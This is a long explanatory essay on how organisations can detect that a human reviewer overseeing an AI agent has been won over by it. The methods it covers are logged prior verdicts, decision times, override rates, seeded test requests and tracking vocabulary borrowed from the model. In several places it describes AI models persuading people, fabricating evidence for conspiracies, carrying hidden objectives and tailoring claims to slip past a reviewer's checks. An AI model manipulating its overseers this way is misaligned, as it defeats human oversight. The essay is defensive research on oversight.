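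Recording a verdict first does the most harm when the AI knows more than the person. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's analysis of difficult cases either before or after forming their own. Overall scores were similar, at 85% and 82%. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). A company whose model is usually right about backups will lose some good decisions if its reviewer has to record a verdict before seeing the model's reasoning. That loss may be worth accepting for the few requests that could do serious damage, but not for hundreds of harmless ones.

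Everett and colleagues also found a reason to hide the baseline from the model. The doctors who went first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. The AI in that trial drifted towards agreement, but an agent seeking approval for a request could use the reviewer's list of what would change her verdict to work out exactly which claims to make.

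### Making the reviewer consider both answers

Listing evidence on both sides might reduce the stubbornness that comes with committing first. The nearest test comes from research on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers per question. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned a language model, and then estimated again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

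After talking to the model, people who had not read the two arguments typically multiplied the odds of its answer by about five, and those who had read them by about three. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Their final probabilities also matched the truth less well, because they trusted the model less and it was right three times in four.

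A second study by Recchia and colleagues shows how checking can go wrong. They paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions, researching each online for about 20 minutes. The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was false. The researchers suspect that people took support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. The reviewer makes the same mistake if she confirms that backups restore cleanly and then feels reassured about contracts. Her list protects her only if it names facts that would differ if the request were dangerous.

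### Preregistration

Scientists use a similar safeguard called preregistration. They file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, so that they cannot later present a chance pattern as the result they were looking for. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the next 25, published after researchers had begun to register their main outcomes in advance, only two did. Other practices also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

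*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the idea to social science done with AI. In its workflow, a person approves the important choices before any results are visible. The paper does not measure how the people in this role behave, so it supports the design only indirectly.

Preregistration also shows how to depart from a plan honestly. Recchia and colleagues preregistered their first study, found logical errors in the plan, and published the corrections alongside the results. They labelled the benefit on questions that the model got wrong as exploratory, meaning that they had not predicted it and readers should trust it less. A reviewer could treat unforeseen evidence the same way. She could rely on a fact missing from her list, but mark it as an addition so that her colleague looks at it more closely.

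### When a changed mind is a corrected mind

The main objection to these safeguards is that people often change their minds because they were wrong. A safeguard that treats every change of mind as a warning sign would protect the reviewer's mistakes as well as her sound judgements.

The *dogmatism paradox* is a puzzle about the extreme version of such a safeguard. Saul Kripke raised it in a lecture in the early 1970s, and Gilbert Harman published it with a reply in his book *Thought* (1973). Suppose the reviewer knows that deleting the backups is unsafe. Then any evidence that it is safe must be misleading, because it points to something false. She does not want to be misled, so it seems she should resolve now to ignore all such evidence, whoever it comes from. Each step looks reasonable, but if she accepted the conclusion, she would ignore the storage engineer and the legal team.

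Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the engineer reports a successful test, the reviewer may no longer know that deletion is unsafe, so she cannot cite that knowledge to justify ignoring the report. In this case she never had the knowledge, since she gave deletion a 25% chance of being safe. A tripwire can therefore only require someone to examine the model's output under better conditions, and should not require the reviewer to disregard it.

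Another principle goes further and tells people to trust their future selves. Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* in *Belief and the Will* (1984):

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

P₀ is a person's probability for a claim A today, and P₁ is their probability for it at some later time. The formula means that their probability for A today, supposing they will later give it a probability of r, should also be r. The reasoning is that they will later know everything they know now and more. If the reviewer learned that she would be 85% confident next week, she should be 85% confident now.

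So her confidence today should equal the average of the confidence levels she might end up with, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose her confidence is 25 and she is about to order an investigation that will leave it at either 85 or 5. She should then expect a one-in-four chance of 85 and a three-in-four chance of 5, because those average out to 25. An honest investigation can change her confidence a lot, but she cannot expect it to raise her confidence on average.

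David Christensen described a case in which the reflection principle fails, in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991). He imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it can predict that in an hour they will be nearly certain they can fly. The principle would have them be nearly certain now, which is absurd. They should not defer to the later belief, because the drug will produce it whether or not they can fly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) made the principle's limits more exact. Roughly, the principle holds for people who are sure that they will change their beliefs only by learning true things and drawing the right conclusions from them.

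To apply Christensen's point, the reviewer can ask herself, before she opens the model's case, whether she already expects it to make her more favourable to the request, however dangerous the request may be. If she does, the conversation resembles the drug more than the investigation.

### Persuasion in both directions

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo give believers evidence against a conspiracy theory they held. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted for two months. Corrected data from 2026, covering 2,044 people, showed similar results. A tripwire that fired at any large change of mind would have flagged these people even though they had become better informed.

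In the first of four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards then argued either for the theory or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two shifts was not significant. Anyone who knew the model's instructions could have predicted the direction of the shift without knowing anything about the theory.

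The participants could not have relied on their impressions for a warning. They rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them, its arguments as stronger, and the two models as about equally unbiased. In a later experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, one person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the model invented evidence. It fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

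The two kinds of influence did differ in how accurate their claims were. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed roughly the same. Requiring confirmed facts should therefore block much of the bad influence and little of the good. Some bad influence will remain, because true but selective claims still moved people a little in the wrong direction.

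### Which changes to treat as suspect

A change to the verdict deserves suspicion if the same conversation would probably have produced it even if the request were dangerous. The log contains clues about this, though nobody can observe it directly.

| What changed the reviewer's mind | Suspect? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed fact from her list | No | She agreed beforehand that it would count |
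| A confirmed fact that she had not foreseen | Only until her colleague agrees that it is relevant | No list is complete |
| An argument that exposed a flaw in her reasoning | Only until a second reviewer has checked a short written version | A sound argument still works when the model is not there to press it |
| Claims by the model that nobody confirmed | Yes | The model could have made them in either case |
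| Praise, repetition or the wish to be finished | Yes | None of these depends on whether the request is safe |
| Nothing that she can name | Yes | Nobody can check it |

Calling a change "suspect" here means only that someone should look at it again. Some suspect changes will turn out to be right, and whose judgement should prevail in those cases is a separate question. The table also lets overseers consider the model's arguments fairly, which a rule that counted only new facts would not.

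Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use another way to tell good influence from bad, comparing it with the effects of a process that many people already accept as fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives opinions on policies, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then gives opinions again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans either discuss them with one of six AI models or talk to a model about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade.

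Across the proposals, the discussions with AI tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the conversations about travel did not. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary models that nobody has told to win an argument. But the polls had also brought people's opinions closer together, which the AI discussions did not do. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts can come from different mechanisms. Their benchmark takes its standard from a trusted process, but it compares outcomes averaged over many people, so it cannot show whether one person changed their mind for a good reason.

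A company could borrow the idea by having three reviewers, who can consult the engineers but not the model, discuss a sample of the requests. If their verdicts shift in the same direction as those of the reviewer who talks to the model, her shift is less worrying. If only hers shift, the colleague has a reason to read her log more closely.

### Recording actions as well as beliefs

A confidence rating may miss some of the model's influence, because changing what people think and changing what they do appear to be partly separate. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged British adults to support one of eight causes. Across two experiments, 14,779 people could sign a real petition with their name and email address or give money to the organisation behind it. A conversation with a model raised the share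 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

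These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they do not show that a person's beliefs and actions are unrelated. With only fifteen points, a standard calculation shows that the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Signing a petition is also very different from approving a deletion. Still, the finding about existing supporters suggests that if a reviewer is already half in favour of a request, the model might get her to approve it without changing her opinion of how safe it is.

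Her baseline should therefore describe what she does as well as what she believes. For each type of request, it could record the share she approves, the conditions she attaches, and how often she checks a claim with someone outside the chat. If in June she still rates the deletion of old backups at 25 but approves half of those requests, the change will show up in the record of her decisions but not in her confidence ratings.

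## Speed of agreement as a warning sign

The log that stores the reviewer's verdicts can also record how long each one took, with almost no extra work. A reviewer who approves a risky request in four seconds has plainly not thought about it. But the time alone is rarely enough to tell why she was quick, and her slowest approvals may be the ones where the model did the most to change her mind.

### Three measures

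*Decision time* is the time between the reviewer opening a request and entering her final verdict. The *override rate* is the share of a system's recommendations that a human reviewer rejects or changes. Each of the agent's requests is in effect a recommendation to approve, so the reviewer's override rate was about 50% in January and 10% in June. *Exchanges before yielding* is the number of the model's replies she reads between a logged refusal and an approval.

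Suppose a reviewer's median time to decide on an AI agent's requests fell from twelve minutes to three over several months. She may have stopped checking arguments that she used to check. But the agent may also have moved on to simpler requests, or she may have learned which two files settle most questions. She could be tired, or have forty requests to clear before a meeting. Decision times alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Monitoring them can also fail to catch a reviewer who has been won over by the agent, because someone who argues with it for an hour and then gives in will have one of the longest times in the log.

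Counting exchanges avoids that last problem but has others. If she used to give in after six replies and now gives in after one, the model may have worn her down, or she may have found that its reasons usually check out. A high count is not reassuring either, because further questions can draw more persuasion from a model, as they did when consultants questioned GPT-4. The count also exists only for requests she first refused, so it cannot show whether the model influenced her first verdicts.

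The override rate means little until someone compares it with how often the system is wrong. Ghanem (2026) recommends this comparison in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for using AI in software security, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". A matching rate can still mislead. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, the reviewer refuses 20, and a later audit finds that 20 were unsafe. Both rates are 10%, but she may have refused all the unsafe requests or, if she chose at random, only about two of them.

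### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It differs from capture because the machine doesn't have to persuade anyone, but both can produce quick approvals.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

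A slow reviewer may be about as likely as a fast one to accept bad AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, although it seemed to make them more severe.

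A reliable machine can make people less careful. Ghanem cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which experts became less vigilant because the automation was consistently right, and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. An agent whose requests are nearly always safe gives its reviewer little practice at refusing.

### The insurance doctors at Cigna

Decision times showed that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were barely reviewing the claims they denied. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of a Cigna system called PXDX. An algorithm picked out claims where the test or treatment was not on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials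 in batches without opening any patient files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. If the doctor had spent forty hours a week on nothing else, each claim would have received about ten seconds. That is too little time to examine a patient's records, however skilled the doctor or easy the case.

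Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that colleagues used it for quick denials.

Cigna had these figures and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. But ProPublica doesn't mention any review time short enough to trigger an inquiry, and the former executive who developed the system considered individual review inefficient. To work as a warning sign, the scorecard would have needed a minimum review time, a set response when doctors fell below it, and someone to monitor it who had no stake in fast denials.

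The case also shows the limits of timing. The doctors were fast because the company had designed the process to work without their judgement, not because anyone had persuaded them. The times also don't show how many denials were wrong. Finding that out requires reopening cases. An outside doctor did so for one patient and ruled that a $350 vitamin D test had been medically necessary. ProPublica later reported figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans from the chair of a congressional committee. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These refusals concerned a different kind of request, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of the error rate in PXDX.

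### Speed and override rates in law

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a check of this kind for American government agencies that use AI. Auditors would examine a random sample of officials' responses to AI recommendations, looking for approvals made faster than a person could physically check the recommendation. Agencies could also monitor how often officials override the system. Caputo would treat an official who never overrode it, or seemed to do so at random, as evidence of missing oversight. For the most serious decisions, officials would have to give their own reasons instead of just confirming what the AI recommended.

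The proposal includes no trial and no threshold for a suspiciously fast approval. A company could set a threshold by timing how long a competent person needs just to read a request and open the relevant records. Approvals faster than that are the only timing result that is hard to explain innocently.

European law is less specific. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. The article sets no minimum decision time or override rate and does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

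As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (see the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. The reviewer's agent would probably not count as high-risk merely because it manages a company's databases.

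Warning labels barely reduced a flattering chatbot's influence, so making overseers aware of a bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address system design and context of use, both of which can cause automation bias. It also finds that the Act's duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce.

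Data protection law gives European employers another reason to track overrides, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Under EU guidance quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority AEPD, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it. An override rate of zero across thousands of cases would weaken a company's claim that its reviewers had such influence.

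Some guidance now calls for the necessary records. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor covers whether an organisation keeps logs and performance indicators for its human oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that employers ask how they log and trace overrides. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act assumes oversight will be effective, and that people should test whether it is for each high-risk use.

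### Seeded test items

A *seeded test item* is a case with a known right answer, slipped into a reviewer's normal work to see whether she still catches errors. Her colleague might take an old request that engineers know would have destroyed data, change the names and dates, and add it to her queue. If she refuses it, he records a catch. If she approves it, the software blocks the action and he records a miss. Either way, he tells her afterwards that it was a test. He also needs to plant some safe requests, or she could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

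Airports have done this for years with software known as threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message explains that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can then see what share of threats each screener catches, which would be hard to measure with real bombs.

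The fake threats may also help screeners stay alert, because people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the misses persisted in a harder baggage task even when people could correct themselves. They reduced the misses by adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

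If unsafe requests are rare, the reviewer may start to miss them for the same reason. Adding unsafe test requests would make them less rare and give her feedback. It is uncertain how far the luggage results apply here, because judging a request is a different task from finding a knife in an image, and the reviewer, unlike a luggage screener, may be given arguments that what she is checking is harmless.

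That difference suggests a way to use seeded items to look for capture in particular. Ghanem proposes a "coincident-failure ratio" to measure whether a checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks:

ρ = (miss rate on the system's own flaws) / (miss rate on flaws planted independently)

A ratio of 1 means that the checker and the system fail independently, and a higher ratio means that the checker is worse at catching this system's flaws than other flaws. To measure the reviewer's ratio, the colleague could plant 40 equally dangerous requests and let the model argue for half of them. If the reviewer misses eight of the 20 with an argument and two of the 20 without, her ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. A tired reviewer should do badly on both sets, leaving the ratio near 1, but one who is persuaded by the model should do worse when it argues.

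If capture eventually affects the overseer's first verdicts, she may approve dangerous requests whether or not the model argues for them. Both miss rates would then rise while the ratio fell back towards 1, so the colleague also has to compare each rate with its January baseline.

These tests take a lot of work. Someone with technical knowledge has to write believable requests, and the reviewer spends time on work that has no other use. At two a week, 40 items take almost five months. Even with that many, a gap as large as eight misses against two would appear about 6% of the time if the model's arguments made no difference. The items also stop being useful once people recognise them. Ghanem recommends treating test sets as sensitive and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learns their contents can prepare for them.

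### What each sign can distinguish

The signs are more informative together. The table shows what to expect under each explanation for the reviewer's growing leniency. These expectations come from reasoning, and no study appears to have tested them on overseers of AI.

| Explanation | Decision time | Override rate | Seeded unsafe requests she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for safer things | Falls | Falls | As many as before |
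| She has become more skilled | Falls | Follows the agent's error rate | As many or more |
| She is tired or overloaded | Usually falls | Usually falls | Fewer, with or without an argument |
| The model wins her over in long arguments | Steady or rises | Falls | Fewer when the model argues |
| Capture has reached her first verdicts | Usually falls | Falls | Fewer, with or without an argument |

Decision time and override rate are much the same in several rows, and the seeded items distinguish those rows better. But even the seeded items cannot distinguish exhaustion from capture that has already affected her first verdicts. To separate the two, the colleague could test her again after a week's rest, or plant requests from an unrelated system, which a captured reviewer should judge better than an exhausted one.

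Speed is still worth recording, because the log covers every decision while seeded items cover only a few. If an overseer's decision time or override rate dropped unusually, her employer could plant more items that month, and suspend her powers only if she failed seeded items. She could also easily satisfy a rule based on time alone by leaving a request open without reviewing it.

### Reviewers, red-teamers and monitors

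For a reviewer who approves requests, the override rate is the most useful measure that is easy to collect, provided the company sorts it by type of request and compares it with an audited error rate. Seeded requests should make up a small, steady part of her queue. If she has time only to skim requests, stricter time rules will not help. Ghanem hypothesizes that, at high volume, people would catch more errors by auditing a sample of reversible actions than by approving each one in advance. This gives a company a reason to reserve her approval for actions that nobody can undo.

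A red-teamer has no recommendations to override, so the nearest equivalent to quick agreement is dropping a suspected fault after the model explains it away. The log should record how many replies that took and whether she ran another test first. The equivalent of a seeded item is a model with a deliberate flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams uncovered the objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Such exercises are feasible but expensive, so a company might run one or two a year. They could catch a red-teamer who has come to trust a model too much, if she does not know which models contain a planted flaw.

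A monitor's work is most like an airport screener's. She reviews a long stream of mostly harmless behaviour and correctly dismisses nearly all of it within seconds. Fast decisions and a low override rate are therefore weak warning signs for her, and she should rely mainly on test items planted in the stream. A colleague can insert records of an agent copying passwords or switching off a log, at a steady rate and in varied forms, and count how many she reports.

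## Adopting the system's vocabulary as a warning sign

Suppose the reviewer writes about "the approval rule" for deletions in her January reports, and by June she calls the same rule "friction", a word the model often uses for it. Her colleague could spot that change by reading the reports, without asking her what she thinks of the rule. But people borrow words from almost anyone they talk to, and most borrowing has nothing to do with being persuaded.

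### Why people take up a partner's words

*Lexical alignment* is people's tendency to adopt each other's words in conversation. It makes talking easier because once two people have settled on a name, they no longer have to work out what the other means. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark had pairs of people match picture cards. Pairs who had needed the word "loafer" to pick out one shoe among several often kept using it after the other shoes were gone, when "shoe" would have been enough.

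Some of this may be automatic. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) summarises an influential account by Pickering and Garrod, in which hearing a word primes the listener to use it. People also adapt to their partner. In one experiment it describes, Mandarin speakers aligned more with a partner they took for a child or a non-native speaker than with a native adult, apparently to make themselves understood. In *The Role of Beliefs in Lexical Alignment* (2011), Holly Branigan and colleagues found that people aligned more with a partner they believed to be a computer than with one they believed to be human, especially if they thought the computer was basic. The reviewer may likewise use the model's name for a database just to make sure the model finds the right one.

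People can keep using a chatbot's words after the conversation ends. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% if it had used the alternative. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner, and the figures were still 58% and 23%. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

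A count of borrowed words could therefore reveal an influence that the reviewer herself would not report. But people in this experiment borrowed the chatbot's words even though it was not trying to persuade them of anything, so a high count is weak evidence of capture.

People also align with a chatbot's language only in some respects. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people had to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly or a terse chatbot. They did not match their chatbot's overall style or message length, and showed no clear sign of adopting the friendly version's positive words. However, their use of 15 out of 37 word categories correlated with the chatbot's, most strongly for work-related words (0.43) and numbers (0.39). The correlation for conjunctions was negative. The results may differ from those of the picture game because that game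 made people name the same objects as the chatbot, whereas a traveller asking for directions has no need to copy its tone.

### Measuring it from transcripts and reports

The colleague can calculate a simple figure each month:

borrowed share = (new terms in her reports that the model used first) / (all new terms in her reports)

A term is "new" if she did not use it in anything she wrote in January. He first discards common words and groups close variants. For example, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), a study of people and AI agents describing shapes to each other, counts "the angular piece", "angular shape" and "angled form" as one term. He then searches the transcripts to check whether the model used each new term before she did.

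The result means little on its own, because people who work on the same subject share words even if they never meet. Linguists control for this with *pseudo-pairs*, which match one person's words with those of someone from a different conversation. The 21 human pseudo-pairs in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* shared only 14 expressions, and 13 of the pairs shared none. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) also found that real pairs shared expressions at a higher rate than pseudo-pairs. The colleague can do the same by comparing the model's transcripts with the reports of someone on another team who handles similar requests but has never spoken to this model. The numbers below are illustrative.

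| Whose reports | New terms | Terms the model had used first | Borrowed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, February | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| The reviewer, June | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Someone on another team, June | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Her share has risen by 25 points since February. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the transcripts grow every month and so contain more of the words anyone in her job might use. The person on the other team shows how large this effect is. The remaining gap of 20 points is about eight of her 40 terms, and with so few terms it could still be chance.

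Long-winded models make the problem worse. The AI agents in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* produced about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, while people produced about 7, and this difference accounted for a nearly sixfold excess in shared terms. If the agent starts writing longer justifications in May, the reviewer's borrowed share may rise even though the agent's influence on her has not changed.

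An overseer's reports are a better place to look for the model's vocabulary than her messages to it. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011) analysed film dialogue and found that two speakers' styles matched less when even one line was skipped between the lines being compared. A word she repeats to the model may be gone by her next message, but one that appears in a report for her manager has lasted longer. The colleague checking her reports has to leave out any that the model drafted, because the words are not hers.

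### Language-model words in ordinary speech

The reviewer could also pick up a model's favourite words without talking to it. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. They tracked 20 words that language models overuse. Fourteen became more common and six became less common. On average, use of the words rose by about 23%, with more weight given to words whose counts were more reliable. Synonyms of those words barely changed in frequency. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift or the language was changing anyway.

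Yakura and colleagues make a stronger case that ChatGPT was the cause. Using 824,634 podcast episodes, they compared each word with others that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, to estimate how common it would have become without ChatGPT. By this estimate, "delve" was 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the expected level, while "boast" and "meticulous" remained more common than expected. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as an AI word, and newer models also use it less.

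A reviewer who starts to write "meticulous" may therefore have picked up the word from a podcast or a different chatbot. The person on the other team is exposed to the same sources, which is another reason to include them. Avoiding well-known AI words also doesn't make a reviewer more trustworthy, since she can drop "delve" and keep opinions she got from the model.

It is unclear how long such habits last. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025) point out in *Will AI shape the way we speak?* that most studies measure alignment within a single interaction and do not test whether repeated interactions change how people normally speak.

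### Whether borrowing predicts a change of mind

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have examined whether overseers who adopt an AI's vocabulary are more likely to change their verdicts. The closest evidence comes from other settings and is mixed.

Much of the evidence comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, found that the relation between the poster's language and the commenter's helped predict which comments would succeed. According to *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), the persuasive comments had similar function words to the original post (words such as "the" and "of") but different content words. This finding is about the persuader's wording and doesn't show whether the poster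 borrowed any of it. But it suggests that borrowing is hard to interpret, because if good arguments tend to bring in new words, a reviewer who has learned something will use new words too.

Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) come closer in *What Gets Echoed?*, which analyzes about 36,000 explanations that posters gave for awarding a delta. On average, 59.8% of the words in an explanation had already appeared in the original post or the winning comment. One poster had argued that most hit musicians were bad. After a commenter replied that pop music serves a purpose at parties and in the background, the poster conceded that he had never thought of "music serving different purposes". But anyone explaining why an argument worked has to mention the argument, and Atkinson and colleagues did not compare these posters with others who kept their opinions.

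In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did compare the two outcomes, but they looked at values, such as achievement or concern for others, instead of words. How well the two sides' values matched in the first exchange did not predict a delta. Over the whole conversation, a mismatch one standard deviation larger went with about 32% lower odds of a delta. The match may be partly a result of persuasion, since the full conversation can include the poster's concession. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh think that commenters came to stress what the poster cared about, in which case the persuaders were the ones who adapted.

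*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated opinions from ways of speaking. In it, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person who disagreed with them.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Changed their stated opinion after the chatbot | Later replies to the person that expressed agreement |
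|---|---|---|
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% |

In a study by Song and colleagues, a chatbot that always disagreed changed significantly more opinions than a balanced one, but its users did not become more disagreeable with the person they dealt with afterwards. Users of a chatbot that always agreed picked up its agreeable manner, although their opinions changed no more often than those of the balanced group. A warning sign based on manner of speech would therefore have flagged the users of the agreeable chatbot instead of the group whose opinions changed more. However, the groups were small, and the study counted expressions of agreement, not borrowed vocabulary.

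Police interrogations are more like the reviewer's situation, because one side is pressing the other to yield. Richardson, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Language Style Matching and Police Interrogation Outcomes*, analysed 64 Canadian interrogations, 25 of which led to a confession. For each of nine types of function word, they calculated

matching = 1 − |p − q| / (p + q)

where p and q are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to that type. If 8% of the interrogator's words are articles and 6% of the suspect's are, the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86.

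Average matching was almost identical with and without a confession (0.85 and 0.86). But in the interrogations that ended in a confession, suspects increasingly matched the interrogator's previous turn more closely than the interrogator matched theirs. Interrogations without a confession showed no significant trend. Richardson and colleagues had removed everything said after the confession, so the pattern came before it. The pattern may not have caused the confessions, because strong evidence could make a suspect both more cooperative and more likely to confess. The study also looked at confessions, which are not changes of belief.

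In other settings, matching another person's language was linked to something other than yielding. *Mimicry Is Presidential* (Romero, 2015) found that American presidential candidates who matched their opponent's style in debates rose in the polls. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, a study of emails and surveys at a technology firm, linked writing like one's colleagues to understanding the firm's values, whereas sharing those values was linked to staying in the job. By analogy, a reviewer who writes like the model may have learned how it describes things without agreeing with it.

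### Who moved towards whom

Models also adopt their users' words. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) describes growing interest in agents designed to do this, partly because earlier studies found that it improves how people see the agent. If the reviewer and the model sound more alike in June than in January, the model may have picked up her vocabulary while hers stayed the same.

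An overseer's own impression is not enough to establish whether she has adopted the system's vocabulary. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 people chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or adjusted its style every turn to match theirs. By objective measures, the adjusting version stayed closer to the user's style over time, yet people rated it as less adaptive than the fixed one.

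The borrowed share partly avoids this problem because it counts only terms that the model used first. For style, the colleague can follow Richardson and colleagues in calculating two scores, one comparing her messages with the model's previous ones and the other comparing the model's messages with her previous ones. Neither method is conclusive. The model and the reviewer may both have found a term in an engineer's ticket, so he should also search the company's documents. Or she might have complained once about a "bottleneck" in February and begun to use the word every week only after the model had repeated it forty times. Judged by dates alone, the word would count as hers, although the model may have made it a habit.

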